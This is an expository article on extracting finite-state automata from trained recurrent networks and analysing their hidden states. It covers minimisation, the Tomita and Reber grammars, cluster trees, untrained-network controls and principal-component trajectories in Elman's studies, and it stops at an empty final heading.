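# Extracting finite-state automata from trained recurrent networks and analysing their hidden states

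## What recurrent networks and finite automata are, and why people tried to match them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it moves among a finite set of states by rules that fit in a table. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, computer scientists and psychologists trained small recurrent networks on strings generated by automata, then tried to extract an automaton from each trained network. A correct automaton would express in a few lines of rules what the network encoded in dozens or hundreds of weights.

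Recurrent networks and finite automata have a common origin. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. Stephen Kleene reworked their ideas in 1956 into what became the theory of finite automata, and Marvin Minsky showed in 1967 that some neural net can simulate any given finite-state machine. Minsky's construction assigns one unit to each pair of state and input symbol. It applies to nets that somebody designs, and doesn't show what a net will compute once a training algorithm has set its weights from examples. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, treats computational ability and trainability separately because an architecture may be capable of a computation and still be very hard to train to perform it.

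### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton begins in the start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, using the transition function to move to the next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

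The running example here is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three consecutive 0s. The strings 10010 and 1011101 belong to it; 000 and 100010 do not. Forcada gives a four-state automaton for this language:

| State | What the string so far looks like | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 (start) | empty, or ends in 1 | q2 | q1 | yes |
| q2 | ends in exactly one 0 | q3 | q1 | yes |
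| q3 | ends in exactly two 0s | q4 | q1 | yes |
| q4 | has contained 000 | q4 | q4 | no |

The machine passes through q1, q2, q3, q1 and q2 as it reads 10010, and accepts the string. When it reads 100010, the third 0 takes it to q4, which it cannot leave.

A regular language is a set of strings for which some finite automaton accepts every string in the set and no others. Kleene showed that these are the languages one can build from single symbols by joining strings end to end, taking unions, and repeating a pattern any number of times (written with a star, so (10)* covers the empty string, 10, 1010 and so on). Every finite set of strings is regular, but the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s is not, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible count of 0s.

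Several automata can accept the same language. Suppose the machine above had a fifth state, r, for strings that end in 1, and q1 were kept for the empty string only. Both q1 and r accept, and both lead to q2 on a 0 and to r on a 1. They are equivalent, because any continuation of the string gives the same result from either state. Minimisation finds all equivalent states and merges them. It starts with two groups, the accepting states {q1, r, q2, q3} and the rejecting states {q4}, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends its members to different groups. A 0 sends q3 to the rejecting group and the other three to the accepting one, so q3 splits off. A 0 now sends q2 to q3 but sends q1 and r to q2, so q2 splits off as well. No symbol sends q1 and r to different groups, so the procedure stops with four groups.

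The result is the minimal automaton, which is unique for each regular language apart from the names of its states. This uniqueness is useful here because machines extracted from trained networks usually have redundant states. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives a worked example in which a six-state machine for the language of strings without 000 is reduced to the four states in the table.

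### Recurrent networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described the architecture that most of the psychological work used, the simple recurrent network. Write h(t) for the hidden state after t symbols, u(t) for the input at step t and y(t) for the output. Then

hᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + Σₖ Vᵢₖ uₖ(t) + bᵢ )

yᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ hⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

where W, V and U are the trained weights, b and c are trained constants, and g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squashes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With N hidden units the hidden state is therefore a point in the cube [0,1]^N, the state space. Elman implemented the recurrence by copying the hidden activations after each step onto a set of "context units", which act as additional inputs at the next step. The input is usually one-hot: each symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 when that symbol arrives and 0 otherwise.

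The second-order network multiplies hidden units by input units instead of adding their contributions. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the form

hᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t−1) uₖ(t) )

With one-hot input, all terms vanish except those for the current symbol. If that is symbol k, the update reduces to h(t) = g(W⁽ᵏ⁾ h(t−1)), so each symbol has its own weight matrix, which determines how the old hidden state maps to the new one. Similarly, an automaton's transition function gives a map from states to states for each symbol. The simple recurrent network also has one map per symbol, but all of its maps share the matrix W and differ only in a constant added before g is applied. Using separate matrices allows the maps to differ more but needs more weights, N²L for L input symbols compared with N² + NL. Giles and colleagues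 thought this freedom made an automaton's transitions easier to learn. In their preliminary comparisons, first-order networks (those that add the state and input terms) converged less often and more slowly, though the extracted automata were the same.

A network resembles an automaton only up to a point. An automaton is in exactly the same state, q1, after 1, after 01 and after 11, but a network will generally have three different hidden states after these strings, perhaps close together. Later symbols may shrink or enlarge the differences, and this determines whether the network keeps behaving like the automaton. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained one network to accept strings made only of 1s. It made no errors on any string up to length 15, but on a string of a hundred 1s its hidden units began to oscillate after about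 the thirtieth symbol, and it rejected the string.

### Two tasks and two test beds

Researchers trained these networks in two ways. In classification, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label (accept or reject) only after the network has read the whole string. Giles and colleagues used one of the hidden units as the output. In prediction, the network predicts the next symbol at every step, so it receives a correction at every step. Giles and colleagues considered classification the harder problem.

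When a network predicts the next symbol in a string, more than one symbol can usually come next. If two symbols are equally likely, the network minimises its error by activating both output units at about 0.5. Its predictions can still be used to accept or reject whole strings. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) fed their network a string one letter at a time and rejected the string at the first letter whose output unit had an activation of 0.3 or less one step earlier. They accepted a string if it reached its end symbol without such a failure.

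For classification the usual test bed was a set of seven languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita chose in 1982 for a study of automaton learning by heuristic search. The language without 000 is the fourth. Watrous and Kuhn counted how many of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less belong to each:

| Tomita language | Strings that belong to it | States in the minimal automaton | Members up to length 10 |
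|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* (only 1s) | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no more than two 0s in a row | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | 561 |

These counts affect how scores should be interpreted, since a network that rejected everything would be right on 2,041 of the 2,047 strings for language 2. Tomita also supplied a short list of positive and negative examples for each language, but a network can fit these examples without learning the language. One of Watrous and Kuhn's networks fitted the examples for language 3 almost perfectly, yet classified only 78% of all strings up to length 10 correctly. They suspected that the examples did not uniquely specify the language.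 The training error did not show which rule the network had learned.

The standard test bed for prediction was a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in experiments on how people learn artificial grammars. One generates a string by walking from node 0 to node 5 and writing down the letter on each arc:

| Node | Arcs out of it |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to node 1, P to node 2 |
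| 1 | S back to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T back to node 2, V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, V to node 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

TXS, PTVV and TSXXTVPS are all grammatical. Each of the five letters labels two arcs that lead to different nodes, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may come next. In TXX, for example, the legal letters are X and S after the first X, but T and V after the second. A good predictor therefore has to keep some information about earlier letters in the string.

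Nodes 1 and 3 both allow exactly S or X next, so a network could make identical predictions at the two. They are not equivalent, however, because an S ends the string at node 3 but not at node 1. Two nodes are equivalent only if they allow all the same continuations, however long. A network whose hidden state encoded only the next prediction would confuse these two nodes and make a wrong prediction one letter later.

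Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings from this grammar. The trained network accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings it was tested on. Given 130,000 strings of random letters, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest. It classified every test string as the automaton would, which raises the question of whether it also worked like an automaton internally.

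### Why researchers wanted an explanation

People could not read what a network had learned from its weights. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, recall that neural networks had long been regarded as black boxes for this reason. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation, and Omlin and Giles wrote that the lack of understandable rules had already limited their use in some fields. A user can, however, check a finite automaton's transition table line by line.

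Cognitive scientists had a different reason. Many linguists held that the order of words in a sentence reflects an abstract structure, and it was natural to suppose that only a system with explicit symbols and rules could master it. Elman asked whether a network without such symbols and rules could learn any of that structure from word order alone. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, connected their small grammars to the same debate through number agreement. In "the dogs that chased the cat are playful", for example, "are" must agree with "dogs", several words back. A network could make correct predictions whether it had learned the grammar or only local regularities. Researchers had to examine the hidden states to tell which, and artificial grammars helped because the experimenter knew the right answer in advance.

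These two motives call for different measures of success. Accuracy is how often a network or an automaton gives the right answer on the task. Fidelity is how often an extracted automaton gives the same answer as the network it came from, right or wrong. The two can differ even in a successful experiment. Giles and colleagues trained networks on a randomly generated ten-state language, and the networks usually misclassified a little under 1% of the strings up to length 15. The correct automaton they extracted had 100% accuracy, so its fidelity fell short of 100% by exactly the network's error rate. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, concluded that extracted rules should be judged by accuracy if the goal is good rules and by fidelity if the goal is to understand the network. A reader of the older papers has to check which of the two a reported percentage measures.

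The analyst first freezes the network's weights, runs it over a set of strings and records the hidden state after every symbol. The analyst then groups the recorded vectors by distance to see whether strings that reach the same automaton state also produce hidden states that lie close together. Grouping discards the order of the hidden states, so the analyst next plots their path through the state space as the network reads a string. To extract an automaton, the analyst then divides the state space into cells, treats each cell as a state, records which cell each symbol leads to, and minimises the resulting machine. Finally, the analyst tests that machine against the network and against the task, on strings not used to build it. For the language without 000, in a clean outcome each symbol would take every hidden state in a given cell to the same next cell, and minimisation would reduce the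 cells to the four states q1 to q4.

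## Grouping hidden states by cluster analysis and checking against an untrained network

Hierarchical cluster analysis arranges the recorded hidden states in a tree, where states close together in the state space join on low branches and distant states join only near the root. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces automaton extraction back to this method. Researchers first found clusters that seemed to match the states of an automaton, then looked for ways to recover the transitions between them. Similar clusters also appear in untrained networks, so a tree from a trained network is weak evidence of what the network learned unless the analyst compares it with a tree from an untrained one.

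### How to build the tree

The analyst computes the distance between every pair of recorded hidden states, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two states' unit activations. The procedure starts with each hidden state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until one remains. In the resulting tree diagram, the height at which two branches join is the distance between the groups when they merged.

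Once groups have several members, the procedure needs a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage takes the distance between their nearest members, complete linkage the distance between their furthest members, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. The choice can change the tree even for four points. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues printed the activations of their trained three-unit network as it read the beginning of a string from the Reber grammar:

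| Letters read | Node of the grammar | Hidden state | Legal next letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start marker only) | 0 | (0.01, 0.00, 0.10) | T, P |
| T | 1 | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | S, X |
| TX | 3 | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | S, X |
| TXX | 2 | (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) | T, V |

The closest pair is T and TX, at a distance of 0.66, so every linkage rule merges these two first. Single linkage then adds TXX, which is 0.69 from TX, and finally the start state, at 0.85. Under complete linkage, TXX is 1.06 from the first pair, which is its distance from T, so it joins the start state instead, at 0.90. The two pairs then join at 1.11. The complete-linkage tree separates the states that predict S or X from those that predict T and one other letter, but the single-linkage tree does not.

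The analyst must also choose a distance measure. Euclidean distance weights every hidden unit equally, including units that the output layer hardly uses. Another choice is whether to cluster the hidden states from each occurrence of a symbol separately or average them across contexts first. Averaging gives a tree small enough to print, but it discards the effect of context, which is what a recurrent network adds to a feedforward one.

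The clustering procedure uses only the distances between hidden states. The analyst then labels each leaf of the tree with the string, its last letter, the next letters the network predicts, or the node of the grammar. Node labels require already knowing the grammar. The same tree can appear to group states by their place in the grammar under one set of labels and by recent letters under another.

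### From NETtalk to the Reber grammar

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, credits Stephen Hanson with suggesting the technique to Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, who had built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk was not recurrent. It took a window of seven letters as input and produced the sound of the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987), they analysed a version with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the sounds right on a dictionary of 1,000 common words. They averaged the hidden activations over every occurrence of each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as the letter c pronounced as k. This gave 79 vectors, which they clustered using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

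The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. They could not find individual units with the same function in different networks, and the final weights were completely different, but the three trees differed only in details. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a further analysis of the same system, added factor analysis to the clustering and again found that the major distinction was between vowels and consonants.

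This result made the method attractive because it recovered something stable from weights that looked arbitrary. But part of the stability came from the task. NETtalk had to produce each sound as a set of articulatory features, and the target codes for vowels included a vowel height (high, medium or low) that almost no consonant's code included. The training targets therefore already separated the two classes. The finer groupings are better evidence of what the network learned on its own.

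Elman applied cluster analysis to a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units, which he had trained to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. After training, he ran the network through the stream once more and collected about 27,000 hidden states. He then averaged the states for each word, which gave 29 vectors. The cluster tree of these vectors divided first into verbs and nouns, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate.

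Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging might have produced these groups without any learning. Words of one category tend to follow the same words, and a hidden state depends on the preceding input, so the average states for "cat" and "mouse" would be similar anyway. Elman therefore clustered all the individual occurrences as well. The upper branches stayed the same, and no occurrence of any word fell into another word's branch.

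Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, concluded that cluster trees like Elman's primarily describe the statistics of the training material. Thornton cited work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had clustered words without using a network. They counted how often each word in a large body of text had particular neighbours one or two places before or after it, and obtained groups much like Elman's. The network may still have learned something, since it has to pick up those statistics from its input, and Finch and Chater themselves took the agreement as a sign that the network was sampling them successfully. But a tidy tree is weaker evidence that the network contains an abstract grammar if word counts alone can produce similar groups.

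The Reber grammar allowed a more exact comparison because its nodes are known. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden states that their three-unit network produced on a small random set of grammatical strings. The clusters matched the grammar's nodes, regardless of the last letter. For instance, one cluster held all the completed strings, whether they ended in V or S, though strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups within it. The network therefore kept some information about how it had reached a node, which a finite automaton would not do.

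They called this close match "rather the exception than the rule". A network with 15 hidden units also learned the grammar perfectly, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 fell into several clusters according to the letter that had led to the node. In automaton terms, the larger network had equivalent states that minimisation would merge. A network can therefore learn the grammar perfectly without its clusters matching the nodes. Having few units could also hurt performance. Some three-unit networks gave nodes 1 and 3 almost identical hidden states, since both allow S or X next, and then could not tell the first X of a string from the second.

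### What a tree leaves out

A cluster tree contains no transitions. It shows that the states after TXX and after PT lie close together, but not which state the network enters when it reads a V from either one. Elman acknowledged this limitation and wanted to see the paths between the states. Jacobsson adds that if the clusters do not match the nodes of a known grammar, the analyst cannot label them and so has no reliable way to tell how they follow one another.

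Distance between hidden states can also mislead about their function. Jacobsson cites Noel Sharkey and Stuart Jackson (1995), who point out that the output layer may treat neighbouring states differently and distant ones alike. Both effects follow from the output equation. If an output unit has a weight of 20 from a hidden unit whose activation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the output unit's total input rises by 4, enough to take its activation from 0.12 to 0.88. Distant states can be treated alike because some changes in the hidden state don't affect the output. Elman's network had 150 hidden units and 31 output units, so its hidden state could move in at least 119 independent directions without changing any output.

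In a recurrent network, the hidden state also determines the next hidden state, so a difference between two hidden states that has no effect on the present output may change a later one. Distinguishing nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar requires such a difference. A tree built from distances between hidden states cannot show which differences will affect later outputs.

### Kolen's untrained network

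John Kolen asked whether the clusters depended on training. He built a simple recurrent network with two hidden units, so that he could plot its states on a plane, and drew its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without training the network, he ran it on all Reber strings of up to eight letters, recorded the hidden states and clustered them.

The states formed tight clumps. In Kolen's tree the branches followed the last letter of the string and then the letter before it, and every group of strings with the same last two letters belonged to a single node of the grammar. The grammar itself guarantees this, because two letters are always enough to identify the node:

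| Node reached | Last two letters of the string so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | start then T, TS, SS |
| 2 | start then P, PT, TT, XT, XX, PX |
| 3 | TX, SX, VP |
| 4 | PV, TV, XV |
| 5 | XS, PS, VV |

No pair of letters appears twice, so any system whose state reflects the last two letters will produce clusters that an analyst can label with nodes, even if it has learned nothing about the grammar. Kolen repeated the experiment with a random second-order network and again found the states arranged by recent letters. He concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training".

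Evidence that hidden states form clusters before training had been in the literature for some years. *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1989) includes a cluster tree of hidden states from an untrained network. The tree has one cluster for each letter, subdivided by the letters that came earlier. A footnote attributes these traces of earlier letters to the recurrent architecture, because the learning algorithm had no reason to produce them. Kolen disagreed with the three about the clusters themselves, which he said they had treated as a product of training.

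Kolen's tree also differed from the trained three-unit tree in a way his conclusion does not address. The untrained network grouped strings by last letter, so those that reach node 2 were split across three branches, one each for strings ending in P, T and X. The trained network put them in one cluster, whatever their last letter. Kolen's control accounts well for clusters that each belong to a single node, and for much of what the 15-unit network showed, but it does not reproduce the merging of different letters that lead to the same node.

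### Why untrained networks form clusters

The explanation is that each symbol shrinks the state space. Take two hidden states x and y of a simple recurrent network and let the same symbol arrive in both cases. The new states are g(Wx + a) and g(Wy + a), where the constant a depends only on the symbol. The slope of the sigmoid g at any point is g(1 − g), which is never more than 1/4, so each unit's activation differs by at most a quarter of the difference in its input. The constant a cancels in that difference, which leaves W(x − y). Writing ‖W‖ for the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector,

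|g(Wx + a) − g(Wy + a)| ≤ (‖W‖/4) · |x − y|

If C = ‖W‖/4 is less than 1, the map is contractive, so reading the same symbol from any two states reduces the distance between them to at most C times what it was. After k shared symbols, the distance is at most Cᵏ times the original distance, which cannot exceed √N because the states lie in the cube [0,1]^N. Two strings with the same last k symbols therefore lead to states within Cᵏ√N of each other, whatever symbols came before and whether or not the network was trained on a grammar.

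The weights that Kolen lists give ‖W‖ ≈ 1.09 and C ≈ 0.27. The hidden states for strings that share their last two letters must then lie within 0.11 of each other, in a square whose diagonal is 1.41. Contraction alone does not separate the clusters, since different letters might send the square to overlapping regions. Kolen observed that the clusters follow automatically once the regions no longer overlap. He suggested that when networks start from very small weights, much of their training time goes into separating these regions.

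A factor of exactly 0.5 makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let the hidden state be a single number h, starting at 3/4. On a 0, h becomes h/2, and on a 1 it becomes h/2 + 1/2. These maps are straight lines instead of sigmoids, but they halve every distance, and no training went into them. The table compares them with the automaton for strings without 000:

| String ends in | Range of h | State of the automaton |
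|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | q1, unless 000 occurred earlier |
| 10 | 1/4 to 1/2 | q2, unless 000 occurred earlier |
| 100 | 1/8 to 1/4 | q3, unless 000 occurred earlier |
| 000 | 0 to 1/8 | q4 |

Clustering h on short strings would produce groups very similar to the four states, but the match fails for the exceptions in the right-hand column. The automaton rejects 0001111, which contains 000 and therefore ends in q4, but accepts 1111111. The two strings end at h = 0.943 and h = 0.998, both well inside the range for q1, and each further 1 halves the gap between them. States q1 to q3 depend on at most the last three symbols, whereas q4 depends on an occurrence of 000 that may be arbitrarily far back, and a contractive map loses all such information. Training must raise ‖W‖ to at least 4 for a simple recurrent network to recognise this language on strings of any length with a fixed margin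 between accepting and rejecting outputs.

How strongly an untrained network contracts depends on its size and starting weights. When the entries of a large N-by-N matrix are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its norm is about 2σ√N. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues started from weights spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, for which σ is about 0.29. With 15 units, multiplying the norm by the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4 gives a contraction factor of about 0.56. When they repeated the same input, such random networks settled to two decimal places after an average of three steps with three units and eight steps with 15, roughly as the estimate predicts. With Kolen's standard deviation of 1, the same formula gives a factor above 1 for any network of more than about four units. Larger networks with such weights may still contract, because most units operate where the sigmoid's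 slope is well below 1/4, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková later showed, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that clustering the states of a contractive network yields a Markov model whose memory varies with the context. This is slightly better for prediction than a Markov model of fixed order L, which always uses the last L symbols. Where many training histories share a long ending, their hidden states crowd together. A clustering algorithm that places more centres in crowded regions divides these states finely, so the model uses more past symbols there. The phrase "architectural bias" comes from Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who had noticed useful structure in untrained networks but had not explained it.

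### What training adds

Tiňo and colleagues also measured how much the bias helps prediction. They clustered the states of untrained networks with 16 hidden units, counted which symbol followed each cluster in the training sequence, and used the counts as predictions. The recurrent weights stayed random, and only the counts came from data. A score of 0 means that every correct symbol was predicted with certainty, and uniform guessing scores 1.

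| Test sequence | Counts on an untrained network | Best variable-memory Markov model | Output of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity changes of a chaotic laser, four symbols | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Nested language, four symbols | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

How much training contributes depends on how far back in the sequence the task reaches. On the laser data, the untrained network already achieved nearly all of the improvement over guessing. On the nested language, training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained network's score and the best possible score of 0.477. Each string in this language has a first half of 1s and 2s and a second half that matches them in reverse order, with a 3 for each 1 and a 4 for each 2, so the last symbol depends on the first however long the string is.

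Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1989) trained a 15-unit network on strings from a reduced Reber grammar and drew cluster trees of its hidden states at three stages. Before training, the states formed one cluster per letter, with traces of earlier letters within each cluster. After 100 passes through the training set, the letters had regrouped by what could follow them, and the traces of earlier letters had almost vanished, so the first and last S of a string produced nearly the same hidden state. By about 700 passes, these two states had separated, and the final S clustered with the final V, which also ends a string. Distances between states had more than doubled.

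The arrangement of the hidden states changed in the 1989 trees, so this sequence is hard to reconcile with one of Kolen's suggestions, that the network mainly adjusts how its output layer maps hidden states to outputs. He argued that some output function could always assign the right node to each cluster of hidden states in a random network, which is true if the function can be arbitrarily complicated. But a simple recurrent network has only one layer of output weights, and Kolen wrote that the clusters have to be arranged to suit that layer.

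The clearest evidence that training can make a network retain more than the most recent symbols comes from tasks that depend on older ones, though these tasks are hard to learn. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained networks on two strings, PSSSP and TSSST, whose last letter must repeat the first. The three S's in the middle call for identical predictions, so the learning algorithm pushes the hidden states of the two strings together at the steps where the network has to keep them apart. A 15-unit network solved the problem after about 10,000 passes, most of them on a plateau. Across networks with 7 to 120 hidden units and strings with 2 to 12 letters between the first and last, the number of passes grew exponentially with the number of intervening letters.

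They then placed a whole Reber grammar between the matching first and last letters. When the inner strings in training had the same statistics after either first letter, the network could not predict the last letter even after 2.4 million presentations. When the inner probabilities differed slightly in training, it predicted the last letter correctly in more than two thirds of the test strings, though less often as the inner part grew longer. The test strings had equal inner statistics, so the inner letters gave no clue to the first letter, and the network must have carried it in the hidden state. Contraction at a fixed rate would have shrunk the difference between the hidden states for the two first letters, but training preserved it long enough to help predict the last letter.

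Some of the structure in Elman's word tree could arise without training. All occurrences of "boy" share their last input, so an untrained contractive network would tend to keep them together and sort them by the preceding word, much as Elman found within each branch. Contraction does not explain why different nouns lie near one another when each occurrence is clustered separately. That part of the tree probably reflects training, though a tree from the same network with its starting weights would have settled the question.

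### Running the comparison

Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained recurrent network with variable-memory Markov models and with the models extracted before training. For a cluster tree, this means repeating the analysis with the same architecture, strings, averaging, distance, linkage rule and labels, but with new random weights drawn from the distribution used at the start of training. Several draws are better than one. Kolen published a single draw for each of his two architectures, which shows that such clusters can arise without training but not how often they do. Researchers now run similar random-weight controls on probes (small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states) and on sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a few active features.

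The trees for the trained and untrained networks need to be drawn to the same scale. The program that drew the 1989 trees scaled each one automatically, so the untrained network's tree looked as well separated as the later ones, even though its distances were less than half as large.

Both trees will usually have clusters, so two differences between the trees are more informative than whether clusters exist. If strings with different last letters but the same node cluster together only in the trained network, as the strings for node 2 did, training has probably merged states. If strings with the same recent letters but different nodes separate only in the trained network, training has probably preserved older information. The Reber grammar cannot provide the second test, because two letters always fix the node. Tomita's fifth language, whose strings have an even number of 0s and an even number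 of 1s, can provide it, because adding a 0 to the front of a string changes its state in the automaton, however long the string is. If the hidden states of long strings still form four clusters that match the automaton's four states, contraction cannot be the reason.

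## Plotting the path of the hidden state with principal components

Cluster trees do not show how a network moves from one hidden state to the next as it reads. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, wanted to see this movement because the states that can follow a given state may matter more than the states it resembles. His network had 70 hidden units, too many to plot directly, so he used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the recorded states varied most, and plotted the path along a few of them. The plots showed, for example, how long the network retained the difference between a singular and a plural subject. But the method ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the output, so a clear pattern in a plot does not establish that the network uses it.

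### How to compute the path

The analyst runs a set of strings through the trained network and records n hidden states h(1), …, h(n). Subtracting their mean m centres them on the origin. The next step is to form the covariance matrix

S = (1/n) Σₜ (h(t) − m)(h(t) − m)ᵀ

whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual units and whose other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of S, which are directions vₖ of length 1, at right angles to one another, that satisfy S vₖ = λₖ vₖ. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the states along vₖ, and the components are numbered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The position of the hidden state on component k at step t is

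zₖ(t) = vₖ · (h(t) − m)

The analyst plots one component against time, or two components against each other, and joins the points for successive symbols. The lines show only the order of the points, because the network jumps from one state to the next without passing through the states in between.

Suppose a network with two hidden units reads "boy hears" and "boys hear" and produces these states:

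| Words read | Hidden state | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| boys | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| boy hears | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0 |
| boys hear | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0 |

The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the covariance matrix has 0.095 on the diagonal and 0.085 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.18, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.01. Component 1 accounts for 95% of the variance and separates nouns from verbs, but both sentences follow the same path along it. Only component 2, with 5% of the variance, separates singular from plural, so an analyst who plotted component 1 alone would conclude that the network ignored grammatical number.

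### Elman's sentences with relative clauses

Elman's 1990 network had learned sentences of two or three words, which contain little grammatical structure. For the 1991 study he wrote a grammar with relative clauses, which could themselves contain relative clauses. The vocabulary had eight common nouns, two names, twelve verb forms, "who" and a full stop. Verbs agreed in number with their subjects. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to match "feed" with "boys" across an intervening singular noun and verb. It also has to predict that no object follows "chases", because "boys" is already its object.

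Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word. It had 26 input units, 70 hidden units and 26 output units, with a 10-unit layer between the input and hidden layers and another between the hidden and output layers. The network could not learn the task from the full mixture of sentences, so he trained it in four phases. Each phase used 10,000 sentences, presented five times, and the proportion with relative clauses rose from none to 25%, 50% and 75%. In the last phase, sentences averaged six words and the longest had 16.

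Elman then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences from the same grammar. He compared its output vector in each context with the vector of actual next-word frequencies. The average cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and did not predict an object.

To find out how it did this, Elman computed the principal components of the hidden states from the training set and plotted test sentences that differed in one grammatical property:

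| Components | Sentences compared | Property that the plot separated |
|---|---|---|
| 2, against time | "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" | number of the main subject |
| 1 and 3 | "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" | whether the verb takes an object, and subject nouns from object nouns |
| 1 and 11 | "boy chases boy" and three longer sentences with relative clauses | depth of embedding |

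Component 4, which he did not plot, separated nouns from verbs.

The plot of component 2 is the strongest evidence that training shaped the paths. The paths of the two sentences separated at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer affected any prediction. Contraction alone would instead shrink the difference at each of the three shared words, and the different verb forms "chases" and "chase" would then tend to push the states apart. This timing is hard to explain without learning, although Elman did not plot an untrained network for comparison.

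In the plot of components 1 and 11, a relative clause followed the same path as the main clause, shifted to one side. A clause nested inside it shifted the path again. The network separated these levels even in "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", although the prediction task does not require it there. After about three levels the pattern degraded. Performance dropped more in sentences with a relative clause in the middle, where the network has to return to an earlier subject, than in sentences with relative clauses only at the end.

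Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that networks of this kind could represent how the parts of a sentence combine. Elman concluded that a network whose states all depend on context can still capture abstract grammatical regularities. He compared words to the numbers dialled on a combination lock, which move the lock from state to state without being stored in it. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) developed this into a general view of grammar, in which rules are constraints on how the system moves between regions of its state space.

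The plots support the modest version of this conclusion, that the hidden state consistently encoded number, verb type and depth for the sentences tested. Two of the four sentences in the number comparison and three of the four in the embedding comparison were new to the network. But the hidden state lost precision after three levels of embedding, so the network had not learned the unlimited recursion of the grammar that generated its data. Elman also noted that he had not tested whether the network could extend its knowledge to noun phrases with new structures.

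### What a projection can hide

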